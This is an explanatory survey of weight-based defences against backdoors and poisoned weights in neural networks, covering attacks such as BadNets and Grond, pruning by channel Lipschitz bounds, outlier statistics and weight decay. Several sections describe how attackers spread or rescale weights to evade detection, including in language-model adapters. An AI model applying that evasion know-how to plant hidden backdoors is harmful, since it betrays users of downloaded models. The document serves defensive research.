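# Weight-based defences against backdoors and poisoned weights in neural networks

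## Backdoors, poisoned weights and the defender's starting point

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. On every other input the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The risk comes from how people obtain networks. Training a large one is expensive, and many users hire a third party to do it, download finished weights from a public repository, or train on data that nobody has checked. Weight poisoning means planting a backdoor in weights that other people will download, use or adapt.

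Weight-based defences work on a network's weights, the numbers inside it, whereas some other defences screen the training data or monitor the inputs of a running model. They rest on the conjecture that a backdoor leaves some weights unusually large, or far from the others in their layer, and that shrinking those weights weakens the backdoor with a tolerable loss of ordinary accuracy. Whether that holds depends on how the backdoor was inserted and what the defender has available. The evidence is also fairly narrow. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had evaluated over 73% of the defences on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

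### Weights, filters and penalties

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights. In an image network, most layers are made of filters. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of the layer, and many papers call it a neuron or a channel. A standard small digit classifier has 16 filters of 5 × 5 = 25 weights in its first layer and 32 filters of 400 weights in its second.

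The norm of a filter measures its overall size and is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A filter with 25 weights of 0.1 has a norm of 0.5. If the other filters in the layer also have norms near 0.5 and one has a norm of 2.0, that one is an outlier. An "outlying weight" is either a single weight or a filter's norm that is far from what is typical of its layer.

The training loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, averaged over the training examples. Training changes every weight a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight penalty is an extra term that grows with the size or deviation of the weights:

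total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss is the ordinary training loss, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which the defender picks. Suppose a layer has four weights, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Weight decay, the standard penalty, is the sum of their squares, 1.06, of which the last weight contributes 1.00. Another option is to sum the squared distances from the layer's mean, 0.3. That gives 0.70, of which the last weight contributes 0.49. With either penalty, training lowers the total loss by shrinking the large weight, unless the task loss rises by more than the penalty falls.

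Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalised distance from the layer's mean in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They borrowed the idea from backdoor research to fix a different fault, in which a network trained to withstand one kind of adversarial input withstands only that kind. Their results show that such a penalty can work during training, but they are not evidence that it removes backdoors.

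### The patch attack and three ways to plant it

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Take a classifier of handwritten digits and a patch of a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digit images are dark. The attacker wants every image with the patch to come out as a 7, whatever digit it shows. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, write the patched image as

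x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original image, Δ the patch, and m a grid of numbers that is 1 under the patch and 0 everywhere else.

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack with one source digit and one target digit at a time, for all 90 pairs, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. They repeated the attack on American road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. A user who checked only clean accuracy would accept the backdoored network in both experiments.

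An attacker who can reach only the training data copies some images, stamps the patch on them, labels them 7 and slips them into the dataset. The victim then trains as usual. The patched copies show all sorts of digits and have only the patch in common, so the easiest way for training to lower the loss on them is to build a patch detector and connect it to the answer 7. Gu and colleagues could see such detectors among the first-layer filters of their digit networks. In the road-sign networks they found none in the first layer, but groups of filters in the last convolutional layer responded only to the sticker. The attacker doesn't need many copies. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, tests with 0.1% to 10% of the training set poisoned. In some versions the attacker leaves the labels correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the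 attack.

An attacker who controls the training run, either as the hired trainer or by tampering with the training code, can change the settings and the loss as well as the data. Some attacks optimise the trigger and the weights together. Others add a penalty to the loss, for instance one that makes the network's internal response to a patched 3 resemble its response to a real 7, so that defences based on comparing internal responses detect little difference. Attackers and defenders can use the same formula for the total loss.

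In the last route, the attacker skips training and edits the weights of a clean, trained classifier until it labels images containing the patch as 7. Hong and colleagues did this on four image datasets without access to the original training data. Their attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg, 2020) instead used optimisation to find a change that kept every weight within a fixed distance of its original value. A very small average relative change was enough to insert a backdoor. This is a problem for the conjecture behind weight-based defences, because a weight that has barely changed need not be an outlier.

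However, every way of planting a backdoor changes the weights, which is the best argument for looking for backdoors there. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences on CIFAR-10, German road signs and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Defences that work on the weights still defeated attacks that hid well in the images or in the network's internal responses, but those attacks had not been designed to hide in the weights. Xu and Koffas then built an attack that limits how much the backdoor shows in the weights, and it resisted the defences much better.

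### Two scores, and why a defence needs both

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. It makes sense to exclude images that already belong to that class, since if the target is 7, a model without a backdoor could also label a patched 7 as 7.

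Suppose a test set has 1,000 digits, 100 of each, so 900 are not sevens. The figures below are invented for illustration. The last column is what Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 990 of 1,000 (99.0%) | 891 of 900 (99.0%) | 9 of 900 (1.0%) |
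| Repaired | 975 of 1,000 (97.5%) | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 864 of 900 (96.0%) |
| Destroyed, answers "3" to everything | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 0 of 900 (0.0%) | 100 of 900 (11.1%) |

Neither clean accuracy nor attack success is enough on its own to compare the models. The backdoored model scores best on clean accuracy, while the destroyed model scores best on attack success because it always answers "3" and so never gives the attacker's target answer, "7".

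Combining the two scores into one number doesn't quite solve this. Wu and colleagues use a rating that subtracts the fall in clean accuracy from the fall in attack success, counting a negative fall in either as zero, then adds 1 and halves the result. The repaired model gets 0.98, but the destroyed model gets 0.55, higher than the 0.50 of an untouched model.

In practice, defences sometimes destroy the models they are applied to. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran defences on clean twins, models trained by the same recipe with no poison or too little to plant a backdoor. ABL, a defence that tries to unlearn suspicious training examples, wrecked 41 of 50 such twins on CIFAR-10. They conclude that any test based on remaining attack success also needs a floor on clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found that only one of the defences they tested on ImageNet-1K combined a low attack success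 rate with usable accuracy; the others left the backdoor working or drove clean accuracy close to zero. They also counted how often papers report these two measures. At AI conferences, about 65% of the defences were reported with an attack success rate and 48% with clean accuracy; at security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%.

A defender in the field doesn't know the trigger and can measure only clean accuracy, whereas a researcher who planted the trigger can also compute the attack success rate.

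### Three starting positions

Some defenders train from scratch on data they can't verify. They have the dataset and control the training code and the whole run, but they don't know whether any examples carry a trigger, which ones do, or what the target is. They can apply weight decay, cap filter norms or penalise outlying weights throughout training. However, the task loss includes any poisoned examples, so removing a backdoor can raise it. Suppose 1% of the images carry the patch, and removing the patch detector would raise the average loss on those images from 0 to 5. The task loss would rise by 0.05, so removing the detector would lower the total loss only if it reduced λ × penalty by more than 0.05. A λ large enough for this may also shrink weights needed to classify ordinary digits.

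A second kind of defender has received a finished model and wants to repair it. This defender can run the model, read and change its weights, and usually has a clean set, which is a small collection of trusted examples. The fine-tuning defences in *BackdoorBench* use a clean set of 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the training data, the route of the attack, the trigger or the target, or even whether there is a backdoor. Abad and colleagues consider even the clean set a strong assumption for models from public repositories, and would rather assume that the defender has similar images that were not in the training set.

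The defender can look for outlying filters and multiply them by a mask (a number, usually between 0 and 1, that shrinks or removes them), or briefly retrain the model on the clean set with a penalty or limit that keeps the weights small. A few methods inspect only the weights and need no images.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is an early example of such a repair, although it chose filters by activity rather than size. It removed filters in the last convolutional layer that had low activity on clean inputs, and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on road signs. A real defender would have seen the same 4% drop in all three cases and could not have told the complete repair from the partial ones.

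Retraining on clean images doesn't reinforce a backdoor as poisoned data would, but it may not remove it either. If a patch detector outputs zero on every clean image, small changes to its weights don't affect the task loss, so retraining on those images doesn't change them. A penalty on the weights still does, which is probably the strongest reason to expect it to improve on plain retraining.

In the remaining position, the defender downloads a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a new task. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the final layers of their backdoored American road-sign network on clean Swedish signs, leaving the trigger-sensitive filters in place. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a model built from a clean network scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. When they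 multiplied the weights leading into the trigger-sensitive filters by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. Strengthening a backdoor this way produces the large weights that a size-based defence is designed to detect. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) found that backdoors in language models can also survive the user's fine-tuning.

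This defender has the received weights and labelled data for the new task, often plenty of it, and controls the fine-tuning. The defender doesn't have the original training data or know the trigger. The target is also uncertain, because the new task may have different classes; in the Swedish experiment, the backdoor lowered accuracy rather than causing one particular wrong answer. The defender can repair the model before fine-tuning, penalise large or outlying weights during it, or do both. Penalties that pull the weights back towards their received values are a common way to preserve what a model has learned, but they are a poor choice here because the received values contain the backdoor.

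In all three positions it makes sense to measure the weights first, because a penalty on outlying weights does little in a model that has none. The defender uses the measurements to choose a penalty and its strength, then applies it during training or repair. The last step is to test the defence against attackers, including some who expect it and have planted the backdoor with it in mind. These tests should also include a clean twin if one is available, since a defence can damage a model that never had a backdoor.

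## Measuring whether a model has outlying weights

Measuring a model's weights takes little compute, but the result depends heavily on which statistic the defender computes for each filter and what they compare it with.

### Why a backdoor tends to need large weights

A trigger usually takes up a small part of the input, yet it has to outweigh the rest. A 3 × 3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels, and the other 1,015 may clearly show a dog. For the network to classify the image as an aeroplane, the patch must raise the aeroplane score above the dog score produced by the rest of the image. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) argued from this that the filters which detect a trigger must be unusually sensitive to small changes in the input.

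To put the argument into numbers, let w be the weights of a single filter and δ the change that the patch makes to its input. The filter's output changes by w · δ, which cannot exceed ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, the norm of the filter times the size of the change. If ‖δ‖ is 0.5 and the output must change by 5 for the later layers to produce the attacker's answer, the filter's norm must be at least 10. If ‖δ‖ is 5, the minimum norm falls to 1.

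Xu and Koffas likewise hold that backdoor training must substantially increase the weights of trigger-related filters. They note that the fine-tuning defence FT-SAM builds on a reported link between filter norms and backdoors. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) reports abnormally strong paths through a backdoored intrusion-detection network, but its authors say they still need stronger experimental evidence.

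A backdoor is therefore likely to involve large weights, but it does not need them. The inequality applies to a single filter, and a network has thousands, so the change can be divided among them. For example, eight filters can each supply an eighth of the change, with a norm of 1.25 instead of 10. Amplification also multiplies from layer to layer, so a factor of 10 can come from one layer or from ten layers that each contribute a factor of 1.26. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, states that a backdoor may cause pronounced changes in the weights of a shallow network, while its effects in a deep network may be subtle and spread across many layers.

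An attacker who controls training can spread a backdoor across many weights. Xu and Koffas designed their attack, Grond, to hide in the weights. After each pass through the training data, it checks every filter and replaces the weights of the most sensitive ones with the layer's mean. Its trigger is a faint pattern optimised on a separate clean model to push images towards the target class. This also helps hide the backdoor, which can rely partly on sensitivities that ordinary training has already produced. Garg's backdoors needed only a very small average change to the weights, which suggests that a backdoor need not create outlying weights.

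### Single weights, filter norms and amplification

The simplest measure divides each weight's distance from its layer's mean, the same distance that Zhao and colleagues penalised, by the layer's standard deviation. It flags many weights even in a clean model. The largest layers of ResNet-18, the 18-layer image classifier used in most of these experiments, have about 2.4 million weights each. If those weights were normally distributed, about 6,400 in each layer would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

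A filter can also have an unusually large norm without containing any outlying weight. For example, in a layer of 32 filters with 400 weights each, 31 filters might have weights of 0.05 and −0.05 in equal numbers, giving each a norm of 1. If the remaining filter has weights of 0.15 and −0.15 in equal numbers, its norm is 3, but each of its weights is only 2.7 standard deviations from the layer's mean. Comparing norms exposes this filter, and it means inspecting 32 numbers instead of 12,800.

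The norm ignores how the weights within a filter are arranged, which affects how strongly the filter can amplify an input. The weights of a 3 × 3 filter form a table with one row for each input channel and one column for each of the nine positions. The table's largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. For a filter with norm 1, the spectral norm lies between 1/3, when the weights act equally in nine perpendicular directions, and 1, when they all act in the same direction. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's weights form a single vector, so the two norms are equal.

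The methods so far compare weights with the rest of their layer, but other comparisons are possible. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) compared the classes in the final layer and found that the weights leading to the attacker's target class were often outliers. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses norms for each class in a similar way and adds the class's bias, the constant that the final layer adds to its score, because an attacker can raise it directly. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) describes training a set of clean networks with the same architecture, fitting a statistical model to their weights, and flagging networks that depart from it. The method caught every backdoored network in its face-recognition tests. However, it requires clean training data and enough computing power to train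 many networks, and a defender with both would have little need to download a model.

Norms can work very well when the defender can isolate what fine-tuning has changed. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that adjusts a language model for a new task while the original weights stay fixed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple norms of the adapters separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly in one test group. This setting is probably easier because the adapter holds only the change, with no original weights to obscure it. The result is also little evidence that norms would work against an attacker who anticipates the measurement. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that low-effort attacks defeated all of its selection rules based on a suspect model's weight magnitudes.

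### Why raw norms mislead before batch normalisation

Most modern image classifiers place batch normalisation after each convolutional layer. It rescales every filter's output using the mean μ and standard deviation s that the output had during training, then applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

output = γ · (w · x − μ) / s + β

(The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Multiplying all the filter's weights by 10 also multiplies w · x, μ and s by 10, so the factor cancels. The network computes the same function as before, although the filter's norm has grown tenfold.

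The raw norm therefore depends on an arbitrary scale. The combined weights, γ · w / s, determine the filter's actual effect. Suppose filter A has a norm of 3 and s = 3, filter B has a norm of 0.5 and s = 0.1, and γ is 1 for both. A's raw norm is six times B's, but after combining, A has a norm of 1 and B has a norm of 5, so B is the one to investigate. A defender who ranks filters by raw norm can remove a harmless filter and leave a sensitive one in place. An attacker can also shrink a suspicious filter's raw weights without changing its output by adjusting the stored μ and s to match.

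Zheng and colleagues deal with this by treating each convolution and its batch normalisation as one layer and measuring the combined weights. These weights can still be rescaled without changing the function. In a plain chain of layers, someone can halve γ and β for one channel and double the next layer's weights for that channel. The two changes cancel because halving a ReLU's input halves its output. The first filter's combined weights are then half as large, while the increase is spread over all the filters of the next layer.

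The stored μ and s can contain evidence of a backdoor. In a companion study, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues observed that triggered images greatly shift the output of a few filters, and that batch normalisation records the mean and standard deviation over clean and poisoned images together. Suppose a filter's output on clean images has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a trigger shifts the mean to 5 without changing the standard deviation. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, the stored values are 0.5 and 1.8. A defender with a clean set would measure 0 and 1 and notice the difference. If only 1% are poisoned, the stored values are 0.05 and 1.12, which are much harder to distinguish from noise.

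### Channel Lipschitz pruning

The method that Zheng and colleagues built on combined weights is called channel Lipschitz pruning. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For one channel of a network, computing the constant exactly is impractical, but multiplying the amplification of successive layers gives an upper bound. For channel k of layer l, the bound is

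‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where wₖ holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the spectral norm of an earlier layer. All the channels of a layer share the earlier layers, so the long product is the same for each of them and drops out of the comparison. The procedure is then short:

1. Combine each convolution with its batch normalisation.
2. For each filter, write the combined weights as a table and compute its spectral norm.
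3. In each layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of these values.
4. Set to zero every filter whose value exceeds the mean plus u standard deviations.

The table gives an approximate bound that is not guaranteed to hold, because an exact calculation would need a far larger matrix that represents the filter at every position in the image.

The method uses no images, and the defender chooses only u. To check that it targets the right filters, Zheng and colleagues measured the trigger-activated change, the average difference in a channel's output with and without the trigger. Computing it requires knowing the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10, most of the channels with an extreme trigger-activated change also had an abnormally high bound.

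They then pruned ResNet-18 models backdoored by seven different attacks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, with u = 3, the average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, they used u = 5, and average attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The highest remaining attack success rate was just under 10%, for an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. Pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

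The comparison with other defences is less reliable. In the CIFAR-10 results, two rival methods have identical scores, to two decimal places, against three of the seven attacks, which looks like a copying error. The results for different poisoning rates also conflict with the text, apparently because the labels for 1% and 10% are reversed. Whichever way the labels go, attack success after pruning was at most about 10%. Replication has been mixed. Xu and Koffas found that a plain patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 49% of the time after pruning with the same method.

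The results depend heavily on u. As Zheng and colleagues lowered it, attack success usually collapsed before clean accuracy began to fall, which left a range of safe values. For a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, any value from 3 to 5 worked. The range was narrowest for an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct. The best value also varied with the architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, an older 16-layer classifier, but 9 did not work on the other networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 as a general choice. A defender without images has to choose a value without testing it, because they cannot measure attack success or clean accuracy.

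### When several filters stand out together

One weakness of the threshold is that outlying filters raise the mean and standard deviation of their layer, and so raise the threshold used to detect them. An example is a layer of 64 filters in which the typical value is 1, with a spread of 0.1, but some filters have a value of 3.

| Filters at 3 | Layer mean | Standard deviation | Distance of each outlier from the mean | Threshold for u = 3 |
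|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.27 | 7.4 standard deviations | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 3.1 | 2.96 |
| 7 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 2.8 | 3.11 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 2.6 | 3.25 |

The method easily removes a single outlier, and it can still remove six. With eight, the threshold is higher than the outliers, so the method removes none of them. Making them larger would not help the method detect them, because the standard deviation grows with them. Even at a value of 300, the eight filters would lie less than 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

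Small layers have a related problem. In a layer of n filters, no filter can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. With ten filters the limit is exactly 3, so u = 3 can never remove anything. With 64 filters the limit is 7.9, so the best setting for VGG-16, about 9, removes nothing from that network's 64-filter layers.

A defender can avoid most of this by replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. Eight outliers among 64 filters hardly change either value. After the usual rescaling to make the numbers comparable, the eight filters in the example lie about 17 units above the median. However, this method also raises more false alarms on clean layers that naturally have a long tail of large filters.

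### How far the measures disagree

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of such measures. It measures the traces that ten attacks leave in the input image, the network's internal responses and its parameters. The main analysis covers 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Nine of the attacks use two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%, and the tenth edits the weights directly.

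They used three measures in parameter space. The first is the channel Lipschitz bound, for which they report the highest value in any layer. The second is the trigger-activated change in the final convolutional layer. The third, which they introduced, divides each channel's trigger-activated change by the change the same trigger causes in a clean model, then multiplies the ratio by the channel's bound. This measure, which they average over the final convolutional layer, is meant to pick out channels that both respond to the trigger and strongly influence the output. Only the bound can be computed from the weights alone.

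Some of their CIFAR-10 results show how differently the measures behave. Trigger size is the distance between an image with the trigger and the same image without it.

| Model | Trigger size | Attack success rate | Highest bound | Trigger-activated change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 6.09 | – | – |
| BadNets (patch), 5% poisoned | 2.84 | 100% | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| Blend (faint image over the whole picture), 5% | 4.92 | 99.8% | 6.49 | 3.05 | 3.68 |
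| WaNet (slight warping), 5% | 1.42 | 98.5% | 6.33 | 10.7 | 9.30 |
| BppAttack (reduced colour depth), 5% | 0.53 | 99.8% | 9.42 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| Adap-Patch (several patches), 0.3% | 6.77 | 92.2% | 9.91 | 3.94 | 10.2 |
| Grond, 5% | 1.62 | 92.9% | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| DFBA (edited weights) | 2.99 | 100% | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

WaNet has one of the lower bounds but the second-largest trigger-activated change, while Adap-Patch has the second-highest bound and a modest change. DFBA routes its backdoor through a single channel in each layer, so it is extreme on the first two measures. It ranks below the ordinary patch attack on the product, because averaging over a layer dilutes one extreme channel.

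Tajalli and colleagues measured agreement between measures with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the parameter measures averaged 0.50 within a dataset and 0.27 across all 76 models (95% interval −0.04 to 0.52). These averages overstate the agreement because the product is calculated from the other two measures. The correlation between those two, the bound and the trigger-activated change, was 0.05. A defender therefore learns very little from a channel's high bound about whether that channel responds to a trigger.

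The bound is also unstable. When four attacks on CIFAR-10 were retrained with different random seeds, it typically varied by 17%, and the order in which it ranked the attacks changed from seed to seed. The order given by the product never changed, but calculating the product requires clean data, the trigger and a clean model trained on the same data, so it is a tool for researchers.

The study offers some support for the idea that small triggers need large weights. Attacks that changed the image less tended to produce models with higher bounds, with an average correlation of −0.28 within datasets. BppAttack, which altered the image least, had a high bound. The relationship is uncertain, though, because the interval for the pooled correlation includes zero, and Grond combined a fairly small trigger with the lowest bound in the table. That Grond model and 14 retrained versions all had lower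 bounds than any of the 28 models used for comparison.

The bound and the trigger-activated change are both defined for convolutional channels. Tajalli and colleagues therefore did not compute them for the vision transformer they also trained, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### False alarms on clean models

A clean model also has filters above the threshold. If the values in each layer of ResNet-18 followed a normal distribution, six or seven of its 4,800 convolutional filters would exceed u = 3 by chance. The defender would see a few filters well above the rest of their layer, just as they might in a backdoored model. Zheng and colleagues report results only for backdoored models, so they don't show how many filters their method removes from a clean one or how that affects its accuracy.

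The highest bound in a model is no better for detecting backdoors. On CIFAR-10, it is 6.09 for the clean model and ranges from 3.18 to 17.8 for the backdoored ones. Across the four datasets, 19 of the 76 backdoored models had a lower value than the clean model trained on the same data, although some of those backdoors barely worked. A cutoff of 10 on CIFAR-10 would pass the clean model and flag DFBA, but it would miss all the patch, blending and warping attacks.

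Outlying weights can have causes other than chance or an attack. Zhao and colleagues found abnormal weights in networks that no one had attacked but that had overfitted to one kind of adversarial input. Fine-tuning can also produce them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared an attacked copy of Phi-2, a small language model, with a trusted clean copy and flagged both weight matrices that the attack had modified. But a model that had been harmlessly adapted also showed anomalies, and the detection procedure requires evidence beyond weight anomalies for its strongest verdict.

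The best control is a group of clean twins trained with different seeds, because a single twin can't show how much clean models normally vary. If the bound varies by 17% between clean CIFAR-10 models as well, values from about 5.1 to 7.1 are normal, and the patch, blending and warping models in the table all fall within that range. A defender without twins can set the flagged filters to zero one at a time and measure accuracy on a clean set. A large drop means that the model needs the filter to classify clean inputs. If accuracy barely changes, the filter may be a trigger detector or redundant, and removing it does little harm in either case.

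## Limiting the size of all weights during training

A defender who trains a model from scratch can limit the size of every weight without first identifying suspicious ones. Weight decay penalizes large weights, while hard limits prevent weights from exceeding a set size. Both are standard training options, so they take little effort to try, and most people already use some weight decay for other reasons.

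### What weight decay does at each step

With plain gradient descent, weight decay changes the update of each weight w to

w ← w − η · (g + λw) = (1 − ηλ) · w − η · g

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the task loss rises as the weight grows, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each step multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1 and then moves it in the direction that lowers the task loss. The term λw comes from a penalty of (λ/2)w². If the penalty in a paper is λw² instead, λ must be half as large to have the same effect.

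With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, common values for image classifiers, the factor is 0.99995, so one step shrinks a weight by only 0.005%. The shrinkage adds up if nothing in the data supports the weight. Training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps per pass, so after 100 passes at a constant learning rate, an unsupported weight has shrunk to 14% of its original value.

Weight decay pulls each weight w toward zero with strength λw, so a weight stays large only if training examples keep pushing it up. Because the task loss is an average, this push depends on the share of examples that benefit from the weight. With the usual classification loss and an input feature that is either 0 or 1, one example can push with a strength of at most 1, so if a share p of the examples supports the feature, their combined push is at most p. Training settles where the push equals λw,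 so the weight cannot exceed p/λ. For λ = 0.02, the limit is 47.5 for a feature that 95% of the examples support and 2.5 for one that 5% support. Poisoned examples are usually a small minority, so weight decay might weaken a backdoor before it does much harm to ordinary classification.

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so if λw is part of the gradient, Adam rescales it too. The variant AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. A λ that works with one optimiser may therefore be far too weak or too strong with another.

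### A model with two weights

The competition between clean evidence and a trigger is easiest to see in a model with one weight for each. Every image shows clear evidence of its true class, which has weight v. A share p = 0.05 of the training images also carries the trigger, which has weight w, and the attacker has given these images the target label. The score in favour of the true class is v on a clean image and v − w on a triggered one. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score into a probability. The total loss is

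(1 − p) · ln(1 + e⁻ᵛ) + p · ln(1 + eᵛ⁻ʷ) + (λ/2)(v² + w²)

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to w and v are both zero, which gives two equations:

p · σ(v − w) = λw

(1 − p) · σ(−v) = λ(v + w)

The left side of the first equation is the push from the poisoned examples, which weakens as the model learns to give them the attacker's label. In the second, the clean examples have to overcome the penalty on v and also the poisoned examples, which pull v down. Solving the equations for three values of λ gives these results:

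| λ | v | w | Probability of the true class, clean image | Probability of the target class, triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 99% | 92% |
| 0.0087 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 91% | 33% |

With the weakest penalty, the trigger influences the output more than the clean evidence does, so the backdoor works. The strongest penalty reverses this, and the clean evidence determines the output even when the trigger is present. The model still classifies clean images correctly, but with a smaller margin.

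The backdoor stops working where v = w. Putting that into the equations gives the λ at which it happens:

λ* = p / (2 · ln((1 − 2p)/p))

For a poisoned share of 0.1%, λ* is about 0.00007. It rises to 0.0011 for 1%, 0.0087 for 5% and 0.024 for 10%. Going from 1% to 10% therefore requires a penalty 22 times as strong, and the model's confidence on clean images at λ* falls from 99% to 89%. No single λ suits every case, so a defender needs some idea of the largest poisoned share they want to withstand.

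The equations don't depend on whether the 5% of examples are malicious. A small stroke might correctly turn one character into another in 5% of the images, and a λ of 0.02 would make the model ignore that stroke too. The main objection to weight decay as a defence is that it suppresses whatever is rare, including legitimate exceptions and small classes.

The values of λ don't carry over to a real network, where large effects often need a smaller sum of squared weights. If the trigger covers nine pixels, nine weights of 0.83 produce the same total as a single weight of 7.5, but their squares sum to 6.3 instead of 56. Two weights of 2.7 in successive layers also give an effect of about 7.5, and their squares sum to 15. Shrinking a filter's weights need not weaken its effect at all if batch normalisation follows the filter.

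The toy model also makes clean classification look too easy. Its clean images all carry equally strong evidence, whereas real data include ambiguous images that the network may misclassify once the penalty has shrunk the weights they depend on. The direction of the effect probably does carry over to real networks, since their task loss is also an average over examples.

### Hard limits on weights and norms

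A hard norm limit leaves a group of weights alone until its norm exceeds a maximum c, and then scales the whole group back:

w ← w · min(1, c/‖w‖)

Clipping instead treats each weight separately and resets any value outside the range from −c to c to the nearest end of the range.

In the two-weight model, any limit on the joint norm √(v² + w²) that is low enough to affect training gives the same weights as weight decay with some value of λ. The backdoor fails once the limit is below about 4.1. Clipping each weight at c is less effective. With c = 5, w rises to 5 while v stops at 4.1, so the trigger outweighs the clean evidence. When c is below about 3.6, both weights reach the limit and cancel, which leaves the model undecided on triggered images. No value of c lets the clean evidence outweigh the trigger, because clipping gives every feature the same maximum weight regardless of how many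 examples support it.

Capping the norm of each filter in a network also treats all filters alike, so a trigger detector that 1% of the images support may grow as large as a filter that all of them need. Unlike weight decay, a cap firmly bounds each filter's amplification, but a backdoor can still spread over several filters or layers. Hard limits therefore make more sense as an addition to weight decay than as a replacement for it.

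### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) tested on real images, in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, whether a penalty can block a backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a number β and tracked how the model changed as β rose from 0, where the poison has no influence, to 1, where it counts fully. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β. A steep early fall means the model learns the backdoor easily. In the two-weight model, the trigger overtakes the clean evidence at a β of about 0.1 when λ = 0.0005, but does not overtake it even at β = 1 when λ = 0.02.

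Most of the experiments used simple classifiers that separate two classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST or aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The classifiers were linear models and support vector machines with a curved boundary, trained on 1,500 images. For photographs, they used features from a pretrained network. The triggers were a 3 × 3 patch on the digits, an 8 × 8 patch on CIFAR-10 and a faint pattern on Imagenette. In the main comparison, 10% of the training images were poisoned.

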